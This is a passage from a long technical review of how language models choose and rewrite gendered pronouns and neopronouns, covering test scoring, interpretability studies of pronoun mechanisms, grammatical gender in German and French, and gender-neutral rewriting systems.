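For example, a model that scores 90, 60, 45 and 30 per cent on the four kinds of story would be following the rule on 30 per cent of items. It would use the latest set on another 30 per cent, copy the first pronoun on 15, copy the latest pronoun on 15 and fall back on *himself* on 10. Its average score is 56 per cent, nearly twice the rate at which it follows the rule.

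The calculation assumes that the shares are the same in all four kinds of story, which is at best roughly true. If a distractor makes a model stop following the rule, D will be lower than the share of rule-following in the easier stories. D is still the best score to start with, because it is the only one in which all four shortcuts fail.

A model can still pass D by taking the first person's pronoun set and putting it in the right form. To catch this, half the stories should introduce the customer first and the baker second. A model that always uses the first person's set, or always the second's, then gets at most half of the D stories right. A few gaps should also require the customer's pronoun, *herself*, to catch a model that uses *dwo* for everyone.

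Measuring these differences precisely takes many stories. With 100 independent stories of each kind, a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of 5 points. The share of copied latest pronouns combines four scores, so its standard error is about 10 points, falling to about 2.5 with 1,600 stories of each kind. Stories built from the same few templates are not independent, so they make the uncertainty larger.

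### Scoring the answers

The expected scores above assume that the model writes its own answer, and forced-choice scoring changes them. If the only options are the reflexives *dwomself*, *himself*, *herself* and *themself*, the model that only copies *dwom* can't give its usual wrong answer. It will probably choose *dwomself* as the closest match, so its score in B rises from 0 to perhaps 100. A forced-choice test should therefore also offer *dwom*, *her* and *him*.

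Forced choice can also misjudge what a model would write. Subramonian and colleagues, whose two versions of the same tests disagreed on about one item in five, worked out one reason why. Let p\* be the pronoun that wins the forced choice, and Pr(p) the probability that the model gives pronoun p at the gap after reading the text so far. A model that writes freely usually draws its next word at random according to these probabilities. If it writes a pronoun in the right form at that point, the chance that it writes a different one from p\* is

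1 − Pr(p\*) / ΣPr(p),

where the sum covers all the pronouns on offer. Suppose the model gives *xe* a probability of 3 per cent, *he* 1 per cent, and *she* and *they* half a per cent each. *Xe* wins the forced choice every time. But it has only three-fifths of the probability that goes to pronouns, so the model would write another pronoun in 40 per cent of such cases. The remaining 95 per cent goes to other words, such as the person's name.

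The second reason is that forced choice also scores the words after the gap. These come from the tester's template, and the model might never have written them.

Disagreement on one in five items is worse than it sounds, because two methods that each count 90 per cent of answers as correct would agree on 82 per cent of items by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Subramonian and colleagues therefore calculated a correlation that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. For the MISGENDERED items, with the model continuing from just before the gap, the correlation ranged from −0.05 to 0.18 across models and pronouns, so agreement was little or no better than chance. It was between 0.40 and 0.76 for TANGO, a test that starts from free writing. For that test, the researchers built the forced-choice sentences from the model's own continuations, so the model was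 at least judging sentences it might produce.

The program that grades generated text checks only the first pronoun, so it misses a wrong one later on. It also counts a continuation with no pronoun as correct and ignores other gendered words. For example, some models insisted that Elizabeth was a girl after reading that Elizabeth's pronouns are *he/him/his*. Human readers catch this, and two of the researchers agreed on 96 per cent of the pronoun labels in a shared sample. But they counted a neopronoun in the wrong form as correct, which is reasonable in a study of misgendering but would hide what the baker stories measure.

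They advise scoring a model in the way people will use it, so a chatbot should write freely. A test of the rule has a different purpose and can reasonably use sentences with gaps, provided the model writes its own answer and the tester reports wrong forms separately from wrong pronouns. Testers should avoid asking the model to explain the grammar, because Kim and Lee found that models that choose between *a* and *an* by sound can still fail when asked directly about the sounds of words.

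### Does training in reasoning help?

Gautam compared six pairs of open models with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of an existing Qwen or Llama model and a version of it that the company DeepSeek had trained further on text written by its reasoning model R1. That text included 600,000 samples of mathematics, code and logic and 200,000 of other kinds. The further-trained models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Gautam gave every model six tests, three of pronoun resolution and three of pronoun fidelity, with five wordings of each question, and collected 847,200 answers in total.

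Accuracy rose on all six tests, by 31 per cent on average. This is a relative gain, so accuracy of 40 per cent would rise to about 52 per cent. On the harder tests with two people in the text, the further-trained models were still only slightly more accurate than random guessing. Accuracy also remained lower for choosing a person's pronoun than for working out whom a pronoun refers to, by 20 percentage points on average.

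The gain doesn't all come from better reasoning about pronouns. Five of the six original models had no training in following instructions, and some of their wrong answers were refusals or words that weren't pronouns. The 8-billion-parameter Llama, one of these five, improved by 68 per cent. The only original with such training, the 70-billion-parameter Llama, gained much less on resolution and got worse on two of the three fidelity tests. Gautam also looked at Qwen models that had ordinary instruction training instead of DeepSeek's. These improved more than the reasoning models on pronoun fidelity but less on resolution. So the training in formal reasoning probably helped models work out whom a pronoun refers to, but the evidence that it taught them to use the right pronoun is weak.

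Gautam and a second annotator also graded 720 answers by hand. Of the 116 that changed from wrong to right after DeepSeek's training, 78 per cent came with a plausible chain of reasoning. In one, Elijah's pronouns are *ae/aer/aer* and the gap is in "Could you lend ___ some money?" The model wrote that it didn't know these pronouns well, identified the gap as an object, recalled that the object forms of *he* and *they* are *him* and *them*, and settled on *aer*. A person meeting *ae* for the first time might use the same analogy. But the answer doesn't always come from the reasoning shown, and this item is easy because *aer* is both the object and the possessive form. The model's initial guess that *aer* was the possessive would have led to the same word.

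Another item shows more clearly that a correct answer can come with mistaken reasoning. Keith's pronouns are *co/co/cos/coself*, and in the sentence to complete, somebody wants to convince ___ to go out with friends. The model's explanation treated *co* as short for a couple of people and described Keith as looking for close friends, but its answer, *co*, was correct. If the gaps had required a standalone possessive, the correct answers would have been *aers* for Elijah, which wasn't in the text, and *cos* for Keith.

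## What happens inside the model when it picks a pronoun

A model can pick the right pronoun through mistaken reasoning, as one did with Keith's *co*, so neither its answers nor its explanations reliably show how it chose. With an open model, researchers can examine the computation directly by recording the numbers the model produces while it reads a sentence, changing some of them partway through, and seeing whether the pronoun changes.

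A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. Each layer updates these states, and the model predicts the next word from the last token's final state. That final state must therefore contain the information that led the model to predict *she* or *they*, mixed with other information about the text.

### Swapping part of a hidden state

A researcher runs the model on two stories about a technician, a base story in which the technician uses *they* and a source story in which the technician uses *she*. The researcher then runs the base story again, replacing the model's state at one layer with the one from the source story. If the answer changes from *they* to *she*, the state at that layer carried the pronoun.

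Replacing the whole state doesn't show which part of it matters. A model usually represents a concept as a combination of many numbers in the state. Suppose a state has only two numbers, (3, 1) in the base story and (1, 5) in the source story, and the model stores the pronoun in their difference (first minus second) and something else in their sum. To swap only the pronoun, the researcher combines the base story's sum, 4, with the source story's difference, −4, which gives the state (0, 4).

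Distributed alignment search, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, learns which combinations to swap. For one source story, the new state is

h_new = R⁻¹ ( K(R h_base) + S(R h_source) ).

Here h_base and h_source are the two states, and R is a rotation, which describes a state along new axes, like the sum and difference in the example. K keeps the values on some of these axes and sets the rest to zero, and S does the reverse. R⁻¹ converts the result back to the original axes. The new state has the source story's values on the chosen axes and the base story's values on all the others.

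The researchers train only the rotation, not the model's weights, until the swap produces the answer their hypothesis predicts. The score is the share of swaps that give the predicted answer on stories not used in training.

### Three candidate mechanisms

Trinley and colleagues used this method on stories from RUFF, the pronoun fidelity test, with ten models from 2024 and 2025. These models are newer than those in the original RUFF study, but a distractor still made them less accurate. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters chose the right pronoun 90.4 per cent of the time without a distractor and 48.8 per cent with one. Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, the most accurate model when there was a distractor, fell from 93.2 to 82.0 per cent.

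The researchers tested for three mechanisms. With group binding, the model stores an occupation together with the pronoun used for it in the text, and retrieves that pronoun when the occupation comes up again. With recency, it repeats the latest pronoun. With stereotype, it uses the pronoun it associates with the occupation, regardless of the pronoun in the text. Group binding gives the right answer in these stories, but the researchers caution that it may rely only on two words appearing in the same sentence, so it could fail on trickier texts.

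To tell the mechanisms apart, the researchers built three sets of 14,400 examples. In each set, two mechanisms predict the same pronoun and the third predicts a different one. The table shows an example from each set, using a technician, whose stereotypical pronoun is *he*.

| Mechanism set apart | Base story | Source story | Group binding predicts | Recency predicts | Stereotype predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
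| Group binding | technician *they*, customer *he* | technician *she* | she | he | he |
| Recency | technician *they*, customer *she* | technician *he* | he | she | he |
| Stereotype | technician *they*, customer *she* | technician *she* | she | she | he |

In the group-binding set, for example, recency and stereotype both predict *he*, so a swap that changes the answer to *she* must have carried over the technician's own pronoun.

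The researchers ran the search on the six models with up to 13 billion parameters and found all three mechanisms in each. At the best layer for each mechanism, the swaps produced the predicted answer 62 to 100 per cent of the time for group binding, 64 to 100 for recency and 60 to 90 for stereotype. No mechanism was strongest in every model.

They then froze each trained rotation and tested it on the other sets. Recency behaved differently from group binding and stereotype. In Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, the recency rotation scored 99 per cent on the recency set but 12 and 0 per cent on the other two. The group-binding and stereotype rotations tended to do well or badly on the same sets, which makes sense if both retrieve a pronoun through the occupation.

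Some of the stereotypes the study reports are only default pronouns. Given no context, the smallest OLMo 2 model chose *he* for all 60 occupations, including nurse and secretary, and the 7-billion-parameter version chose *she* for most of them, including accountant and surgeon. The claim that the mechanisms sit at different depths in the network is also weakly supported. All three mechanisms were strongest at layer 8 in the smaller Llama model, and the paper gives conflicting layers for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model.

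### What the mixture explains

To see how the mechanisms combine, Trinley and colleagues swapped whole states in all ten models and recorded the probabilities of *he*, *she* and *they*. They then fitted a formula that gives each pronoun a a score:

score(a) = w_G [a = g] + w_R(r) [a = r] + w_S(s) [a = s]

Here g, r and s are the pronouns that group binding, recency and stereotype predict. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, and the w's are weights fitted separately for each model. A pronoun's probability is proportional to e raised to its score. Suppose the three weights are 1, 2 and 1, the technician uses *they*, the customer uses *she* and the stereotype is *he*. The formula then gives *she* a probability of 58 per cent, and *they* and *he* 21 per cent each.

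According to the paper, this mixture accounts for 91 to 99.5 per cent of the models' behaviour. The figure is a Jensen–Shannon similarity, which measures how alike two sets of probabilities are and equals 1 when they are identical. It is not the share of answers the formula gets right, and high values are easy to reach. If a model gave the three pronouns probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, a formula that gave each a third would score about 0.98.

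A single mechanism also fits well. Across the ten models, recency alone scores 0.856 to 0.985, stereotype alone 0.870 to 0.991, and group binding alone 0.700 to 0.980. The full mixture scores 0.915 to 0.995, so combining the mechanisms usually helps, though often only slightly.

Leaving out group binding lowers the fit by at most 0.024 and improves it in two models, so the researchers conclude that models rely mainly on recency and stereotype. The improvement is odd, because the full formula could match the shorter one by setting the weight on group binding to zero. Either the fitting stopped too early or the formulas were scored on different data from the data they were fitted to. In both cases, differences of one or two hundredths mean little.

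### Two ways of copying

Trinley and colleagues also looked for the attention heads that do the copying. Attention heads are components that move information from earlier tokens to the current one. Earlier research had found that some heads copy text piece by piece and others copy whole words as units of meaning. Here, copying by unit would mean retrieving the occupation together with its pronoun, as in group binding and stereotype, while copying the surface form would mean repeating the latest pronoun.

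The researchers compared stories that differ only in whether the technician's or the customer's sentence comes first. They copied the output of one head at a time from one version to the other and ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the pronoun in question. Then they switched off the highest-ranked heads and measured accuracy on 50 other stories.

A few attention heads do most of the copying by unit. Switching off 11 of them lowered the smallest OLMo model's accuracy from 94 to 16 per cent, while switching off 11 random heads lowered it by 7 percentage points. In Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, switching off 29 heads lowered accuracy from 88 to 30 per cent. The smaller Llama model was an exception, because switching off the targeted heads had no more effect than switching off random ones.

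Copying of surface forms is mostly spread over many heads with small effects. In the smallest OLMo model, the researchers had to switch off 72 of these heads to lower accuracy from 80 to 44 per cent, and switching off 72 random heads lowered it by 22 points. In Qwen, however, switching off just one of these heads raised accuracy from 46 to 90 per cent. A head that repeats the latest pronoun interferes when that pronoun refers to the customer, so the two ways of copying seem to compete.

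These findings cover only *he*, *she* and *they*. Trinley and colleagues left out *xe*, which is rare in training text and splits into several tokens, and they say they can't tell whether neopronouns work the same way. Some of the findings probably carry over. Models don't associate any occupation with *xe*, so stereotype would always count against it. Recency would favour *xe* only when the last person mentioned uses it. Heads that copy whole words can handle words made of several tokens, so copying by unit might work for *xem* too, but nobody has checked.

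### Finding structure that the model does not use

Distributed alignment search trains a rotation to produce the predicted answer, so the rotation might produce that answer in a way the model never uses on its own.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen with a rule that no English speaker or competent model follows, which puts a singular verb after *the man* and a plural verb after *the woman*. A model's state differs between sentences about men and sentences about women, and an unrelated direction in the state makes a plural verb more likely. A swap along an axis between the two links them, so that a woman in the source story pushes the base story towards *are*. The paper reports such an axis in the version of Pythia with about 1 billion parameters.

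Trinley and colleagues needed a slightly more flexible method than a plain rotation, which produced a weaker effect. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if researchers may transform the states in any reversible way, they can align any network with any algorithm, even a network that can't do the task, so a successful alignment proves nothing. Trinley and colleagues used rotations, so this extreme case doesn't apply to them.

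A milder problem is that swapping a learned part of a state often changes the output more than swapping the whole state, as Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found in *Whose Effect Is It?* Suppose a state consists of two numbers, and the output depends only on the second. If going from the base to the source story changes only the first number, by 1, swapping the whole state has no effect. But a swap along the diagonal between the two numbers moves each of them by a half, so the output changes. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) had already described this illusion.

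Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to the training objective. The usual objective, cross-entropy, keeps rewarding a rotation for making the target word more probable, even beyond the probability the source story itself would give it. When they instead trained the rotation to match the effect of swapping the whole state, most of the excess disappeared. Trinley and colleagues used cross-entropy, so their swap scores may be too high. This problem does not affect the mixture because it relied on whole-state swaps.

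Researchers can use several controls to tell a real mechanism from a spurious one. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used some of them in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, a study of how models keep a flower's real colour apart from its colour in a painting. They compared their learned axes with random ones and checked that axes trained on one kind of context, such as a belief, also worked for others, such as the past. A rotation that only fitted its training examples would be unlikely to carry over like this.

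| Control | Sign of a spurious result | In the pronoun study |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole state at the same place | The part has an effect and the whole has none | Only for the mixture |
| Swap along random axes | Random axes do about as well | Not reported |
| Remove the part that the search found | The model does the task as well as before | For attention heads, but not for the axes |
| Try the trained rotation on other data | The effect disappears | Between the three sets of stories |

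Removing part of a model is an especially useful way to check whether the model needs it. Sutter and colleagues found two axes in a Llama model that seemed to control carrying the one in addition. Although the axes could change the answer, the model didn't need them. With both removed, it still got 98.8 per cent of its sums right, compared with 99.1 before.

The head experiments are the strongest part of the pronoun study, because the researchers damaged the model and compared the result with random damage. The evidence for three separate sets of axes is weaker. In Qwen, the rotation trained for stereotype scored 100 per cent on the examples meant to isolate group binding, while the rotation trained for group binding scored 93 per cent. Qwen may have both mechanisms, or training a rotation may be able to push the model to whichever pronoun the researchers choose.

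### German articles: a rule or a stock of phrases?

*Understanding or Memorizing?* (Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold, 2026) studies how models choose the German word for *the*, which depends on the noun's gender and case (its grammatical role).

| Case | Masculine | Neuter | Feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominative (subject) | der | das | die |
| Accusative (direct object) | den | das | die |
| Dative (indirect object) | dem | dem | der |
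| Genitive (possessor) | des | des | der |

German has six definite articles for the twelve combinations of gender and case in the singular, so some articles have more than one use. *Der*, for example, is masculine as a subject and feminine as an indirect object. A model that works with gender and case should treat these two uses differently, while one that has memorised which words go together may confuse them.

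The researchers took sentences from German Wikipedia, hid the article in each, and calculated how each of the model's weights would have to change to make a different article more likely. They trained a small additional network to represent one such change, for example from *die* to *der* in the nominative, as a single direction in which to adjust the weights. They also trained it to change nothing in the other ten cells. They then applied the adjustment, keeping it small enough not to damage the model's general ability, and checked the effect on all twelve cells.

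Changing *die* to *der* in the nominative means treating feminine nouns as masculine. If the model follows a gender rule, this adjustment should either leave the feminine dative article *der* unchanged or shift it towards the masculine *dem*. In five of the six models, it instead made *der* more likely in the feminine dative, so it had favoured the word *der* rather than the masculine gender. Other combinations of case and gender did change as a gender rule would predict, so the researchers describe a mixture of the two effects.

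Drechsel and colleagues also compared the 1,000 weights that each adjustment changed most. Pairs of adjustments between the same two articles, such as *der* and *die* in different cases, shared up to 75 to 90 per cent of these weights on average, and adjustments involving different articles shared up to 39 per cent. They take this as further evidence against a pure rule. But the overlap also fits a model that works entirely by rule, because such a model still has to make the word *der* more or less likely in the end, and it could use the same weights for that step each time.

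The spillover to feminine datives is better evidence, since it happened despite training to prevent it. But most changes in probability were tiny, under one percentage point, and the change from *der* to *die* in the nominative was 0.04 points in GermanBERT, one of the smaller models. The labels for gender and case came from a program that was right in 82 per cent of the examples the researchers checked by hand. The largest model, with only 3.2 billion parameters, was the only one without the spillover to feminine datives, which may mean that larger models memorise less.

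Drechsel and colleagues have good evidence that these models do not choose articles purely by rule. But one method and six fairly small models can't establish their broader claim that models must therefore also learn more complicated grammar by memorising.

### Learning the gender of a new noun

Experiments with new words suggest the opposite. For *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models using few-shot learning*, Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2024) trained two small models on 80 million words of French, roughly as many as a child hears by the age of 10 to 12. One was a decoder-only model and the other was an LSTM, an older design that reads word by word and updates a running memory.

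Researchers made each new noun by averaging the numbers that represent two similar nouns of opposite gender, such as *bague* (ring, feminine) and *bracelet* (masculine). They then trained the model on one to ten sentences that showed the noun's gender, for example by using *le* or *la*. The training changed only the table of numbers that represent words, not the layers that process them. The test used a different construction, in which the model had to choose, for example, between *vert* and *verte* ("green").

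After one sentence, the LSTM chose the right adjective for 96.5 per cent of masculine nouns and 82.4 per cent of feminine ones. The decoder-only model learned more slowly, reaching 98.0 and 88.6 per cent after five sentences. A model that had only stored phrases with *la* would have had no reason to choose *verte*, so something in the network must connect *la* with *verte*.

Twenty-five native French speakers did a similar test with invented nouns while the example sentence stayed on the screen. They scored above 75 per cent on adjectives and participles, which was lower than the models' scores. When choosing between *lequel* and *laquelle* ("which"), they were close to chance on feminine nouns. Like the models, they leaned towards the masculine, but people and models learned so differently that their scores are hard to compare.

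Sukumaran and colleagues doubt that their models treat gender as a property of the noun, as people do. The decoder-only model also changed its entry for *le*, even when *le* did not appear in the learning sentences, which suggests that it groups words that often occur together. The new nouns weren't completely new either, since an average of *bague* and *bracelet* already lies between the two genders and one sentence only has to shift it toward one of them.

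Oba and colleagues' small English models rarely managed this step, but they were trained on a fifth as much text and had to learn the new words during their original training.

### Neurons for gendered and neutral words

In *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, You, Nikeghbal and Diesner (2026) searched versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 with 7 to 8 billion parameters for neurons that respond mainly to masculine, feminine or neutral sentences. A neuron is a single number inside a layer that researchers can switch off individually. The neutral sentences used *they* and words such as *person*, but no neopronouns. With a set of 8,600 sentences per category, the researchers found most of the neurons in the first three layers.

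To test the neurons, the researchers asked the models to rewrite a sentence in one of the three forms and switched off the neurons for the other two. On the larger set of sentences, the share of feminine words in Qwen's feminine rewrites rose by 0.17 percentage points, or about one extra feminine word in 590. The share of neutral words in neutral rewrites rose by 0.22 points in Qwen but fell by 0.31 points in Llama. On a smaller set of sentences, neither model produced more neutral words.

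Human judges saw a clearer benefit. With neurons switched off, two annotators found the intended gender in 99.0 and 94.4 per cent of the rewrites, up from 85.4 and 86.9 per cent. They disagreed about whether switching them off harmed the meaning.

The researchers compared the neurons they selected with those selected by two other methods, but did not report switching off random neurons for comparison. They chose neurons by how they responded to gendered sentences, and most of these neurons are in the early layers, so many may only detect words like *she* in the input. If so, switching them off could help a masculine rewrite by hiding the original pronoun from the model. Switching off neurons is useful for controlling the output, but it reveals little about how a model chooses a pronoun, and there is hardly any sign of a separate neutral category.

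### Memorised or rule-based?

Applying a rule requires some memorised facts. A German speaker has to memorise that *Mädchen* is neuter, but can then use a rule to choose *das* or *dem*. The French experiment separates the fact from the rule, because the noun's gender was new to the model but the agreement came from what it had already learned.

To use a neopronoun, a model likewise has to memorise its forms and then apply a rule to pick one. It may have learned that rule well from *he* and *she* and still write *him*, because it defaults to a frequent word or repeats the most recent pronoun. Trinley and colleagues found that several such mechanisms can be active and compete in the same model at once.

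One model can both memorise and follow rules, so it is more useful to ask how far each mechanism extends beyond the words the model was trained on. Researchers could train a rotation on stories with *he*, *she* and *they*, then use it to swap *xe* into a story, much as Steele and colleagues applied a rotation trained on beliefs to the past. If the swap worked, the model would have a general place for a person's pronoun, whatever the word. They would have to score *xem* over all its tokens, or use a model with *xem* added as a single token, as Ovalle and colleagues did. Swapping the whole state at the same layer would show whether the model itself carries *xe* through that layer.

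## Rewriting English text in gender-neutral form

Most rewriters for English replace *he* and *she* with singular *they*. A translation service might use one to offer *they* as an alternative when translating from a language such as Turkish, which uses the same pronoun for *he* and *she*, and a writing tool might use one to suggest changes to a job advertisement. The task is easier in English than in German, French, Italian or Polish, which mark gender on many more words.

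### One sentence, step by step

To rewrite "The policewoman says she is proud of her team, which trusts her," a program can start with the words that have only one neutral counterpart. *She* and *he* always become *they*, *him* becomes *them*, and a list of nouns supplies *police officer* for *policewoman*.

The sentence now contains "they is", so the program has to correct the verb. It needs a parser, which works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, to find the verbs whose subject was *she* or *he*. Changing every verb that ends in *-s* would also change *says* and *trusts*, whose subjects, the officer and the team, are still singular. Here only *is* needs to change, and it becomes *are*.

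The program must still decide whether *her* becomes *them* or *their*, and whether *his* becomes *their* (as in "their book") or *theirs* (as in "the book is theirs"). It can use the parser again, or it can try each possibility and use a language model to pick the most natural sentence.

| Stage | Text | Edits still needed | Word error rate (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The policewoman says she is proud of her team, which trusts her. | 6 | 46.2 |
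| Fixed words replaced | The police officer says they is proud of her team, which trusts her. | 3 | 23.1 |
| Verb repaired | The police officer says they are proud of her team, which trusts her. | 2 | 15.4 |
| Ambiguous forms settled | The police officer says they are proud of their team, which trusts them. | 0 | 0 |

The reference, in the last row, has 13 words. Turning the original into the reference takes five substitutions and one insertion, which is needed because *policewoman* becomes two words. The original's word error rate is therefore 6/13, or 46.2 per cent.

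The measure weights all mistakes equally. A program that ended the sentence with "trusts their" would score 1/13, or 7.7 per cent, and so would one that wrote *officer* instead of *police officer*, even though *officer* is correct English.

### The two rewriters of 2021

Sun, Webster and colleagues (2021) combined these steps in one program in *They, Them, Theirs*. For *her* and *his*, the program generates every possible version of the sentence and keeps the one with the lowest GPT-2 perplexity.

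Few texts exist in both a gendered and a neutral version, so the researchers used the program to make training pairs for a neural model. From 100 million Wikipedia sentences, they kept the 15 million that had pronouns of just one gender and ran the program on them. They then trained a small model to turn each original into its rewritten version. In three in ten training pairs, the original needed no change, so that the model would also learn when to leave a sentence alone.

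Vanmassenhove, Emmery and Shterionov (2021), in *NeuTral Rewriter*, took the same approach with different tools. Their program uses a parser to distinguish the different uses of *her* and *his*. It then corrects verbs with LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, which treats "they works" as an ordinary grammar error. They ran the program on 2.26 million Reddit sentences and trained a neural model on the output.

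Both teams tested on sentences that people had rewritten or corrected. Sun and colleagues used 500 sentences from Twitter, Reddit, news articles, film quotes and jokes. Vanmassenhove and colleagues used 500 from Reddit, 500 from subtitles and 3,167 artificial ones from WinoBias, a test of gender bias. The table gives word error rates in per cent.

| Test set | Unchanged text | Rules | Trained model |
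|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, mixed sources | 12.40 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| NeuTral Rewriter, artificial sentences | 8.76 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| NeuTral Rewriter, subtitles | 14.09 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| NeuTral Rewriter, Reddit | 11.02 | 0.52 | 0.02 |

The two systems' scores aren't directly comparable because they come from different test sentences. Vanmassenhove and colleagues asked for the other team's sentences but hadn't received them. The noun lists also differ. One program changes *chairman* to *chair* and the other changes it to *chairperson*, so each would lose points on the other's test for a correct answer.

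### Why a trained model can beat the rules that taught it

Both trained models had better grammar than the programs that produced their training data. Given "She sings in the shower and dances in the dark", the rules of Sun and colleagues produced "They sing in the shower and dances in the dark", because the parser missed the second verb. Their trained model wrote *dance*. The NeuTral rules turned "He's worked hard" into "They are worked hard" and made 43 errors on the Reddit sentences. The trained model made six errors on the same sentences, none of them in grammar. In four cases it removed extra spaces, and in two it failed on an unfamiliar character.

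The likely reason is that the rules' mistakes are irregular. A parser may miss a second verb in one sentence but find it in most similar ones, so the training data contains far more correct examples than wrong ones. The model learns the usual pattern, whereas the program depends on the parser getting each new sentence right. But if the rules always got a construction wrong, the model would learn the error.

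The rules of Sun and colleagues still outperformed their model overall because nearly half of the model's mistakes involved spaces, emojis and symbols. The model was trained on clean Wikipedia sentences but tested on Twitter text. The NeuTral model was trained on Reddit text, which helps explain its very low error rate on Reddit. Vanmassenhove and colleagues also credit their better rules, which produced better training examples.

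That low error rate calls for some caution, because Rarrick, Naik and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English*, could not reproduce the neural model's results on its own test data.

### Rules against a large language model

Rarrick and colleagues were able to run Sun and colleagues' rules, and compared them with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. The test sentences, translated into English from four languages without gendered pronouns, contained no gendered words except pronouns. GPT-3.5 received five solved examples and an instruction to make the text gender-neutral without changing anything else.

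| Original language | Sentences right, rules | Sentences right, GPT-3.5 | Word error rate, rules | Word error rate, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 96.2 | 98.9 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Hungarian | 96.1 | 97.0 | 0.53 | 1.20 |
| Finnish | 95.2 | 96.8 | 0.62 | 1.54 |
| Persian | 94.4 | 97.8 | 0.65 | 1.01 |

GPT-3.5 got more sentences entirely right than the rules did, but it had a higher word error rate in three of the four languages because it changed more in the sentences it got wrong. On the Finnish set, its wrong sentences each contained three to four times as many word errors as those from the rules. Most of its mistakes were changes unrelated to gender, or a reply of "None" when the sentence needed rewriting. Without the solved examples, it also turned "She saw her play baseball" into "They saw themselves play baseball", which is about one person instead of two.

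Larger models have since done about as well on simple sentences. For their study of neurons, You et al. had Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, write neutral versions of gendered sentences. They checked 100 of these by hand and found 96 correct. In most of the errors, the model had neutralised too much.

### Texts about more than one person

All these tests let the rewriter replace everyone's gendered pronouns with forms of *they*. This turns "She gave him her umbrella" into "They gave them their umbrella", and the reader can no longer tell whose umbrella it was. If the man uses *he*, the new sentence also misgenders him. Sun and colleagues excluded sentences about more than one person, and Vanmassenhove and colleagues state that their rewriter cannot change the pronouns of only one person in a sentence.

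To rewrite "She gave him her umbrella" as "They gave him their umbrella", a program must identify *she* and *her* as one person and *him* as another. This step is called pronoun resolution, and the rest is easy once it is done. In *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation*, Lund, Omelianchuk and Samokhin (2023) used NeuralCoref, a coreference program, to group the words that refer to each person, then replaced the pronouns in one group and corrected the verbs to match. The weak point is NeuralCoref, which did badly on the Winogender sentences even with *he* and *she*.

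They did this to train grammar checkers, which can undo neutral wording. Checkers changed *their* to *his* in "I asked Alex their phone number", and changed "They are a linguist" to "They are linguists". The scores of three strong checkers fell by 6 to 10 points when singular *they* replaced *he* or *she* in the test sentences.

#### Swapping in a neopronoun

Once the person is identified, switching to a neopronoun requires only a table of forms. In one way this is simpler than switching to *they*, because *xe* takes the same verb form as *she*. The example becomes "The police officer says xe is proud of xyr team, which trusts xem". The two uses of *her* must still be told apart, since "her team" becomes "xyr team" but "trusts her" becomes "trusts xem". *NL-Augmenter* (2021), a collection of text-altering tools that includes one for neopronouns, points out that a plain find-and-replace fails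 for this reason.

Rarrick and colleagues avoid that problem by working from a gender-neutral version of the sentence. Because *they*, *them*, *their*, *theirs* and *themselves* are all different, you can tell the grammatical role of each pronoun in a correct neutral version, and a second look-up can then insert any other set. This method produced correct *he* and *she* versions for 98 to 99.5 per cent of sentences, and the same look-up would work for *xe*. A table also can't revert to more familiar pronouns, whereas Shan and colleagues found that models writing freely replaced neopronouns with *he* or *she*.

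#### Correcting the pronouns of a particular person

*MisgenderMender* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2024) tested how well programs correct misgendering when given the person's pronouns. Language models had written the test sentences about transgender and nonbinary public figures, none of whom used neopronouns. Human judges found that GPT-4 corrected the misgendering in 97.0 per cent of its edits and made unnecessary changes in 4.6 per cent. A program that used word lists corrected it in 78.7 per cent of its edits and made unnecessary changes in 28.1 per cent.

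The program and GPT-4 tended to make different kinds of errors. In one sentence, the writer disagreed with people who think of a certain trans woman as a man. The program replaced *man* with *woman*, which turned the sentence into a denial that she was a woman. GPT-4 rewrote that sentence correctly, but elsewhere it added an invented sentence about the actor Elliot Page's friendship with a co-star.

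The 97 per cent figure covers only sentences that people had already marked as misgendering someone. When GPT-4 had to find such sentences itself among the model-written texts, only 43 per cent of those it flagged contained misgendering. An automatic corrector built on it would often have tried to correct sentences that were fine. Human annotators also had trouble. In the first round of labelling, they misidentified whom a pronoun referred to so often that the researchers discarded the round and rewrote the instructions.

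A more recent study better shows how large models handle texts about two people. In *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 11,270 Reddit posts about conflicts so that the narrator and the other party each appeared as a man and as a woman, in all four combinations. The researchers checked 50 rewrites and found that the narrator had the intended gender in 92 per cent and the other party in all of them. The posts averaged about 350 words, far longer than any test sentence from 2021. The study used only *he* and *she*, but GPT-4o mostly managed the hard part of the task, which is choosing whose gender to change.

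### When nobody asked for a change of gender

Most people who ask a chatbot to rewrite or summarise a text give it no instructions about pronouns. *ProText*, a test from March 2026, measures what models do without such instructions. In the test, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash often gave a gender to people whose gender the text had left open.

A hundred native English speakers from Ireland, India and the United States wrote the texts that Kotek and colleagues used. The texts average 66 words and resemble messages or emails. Each identifies its main person by name, title, occupation or family relation. These words suggest a man, a woman or neither, and the text refers to the person as *he*, *she* or *they*, or uses no pronoun. The researchers counted it as an error if a rewrite changed the person's gender or added one that the original did not give. Another model graded the rewrites, and people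 checked them.

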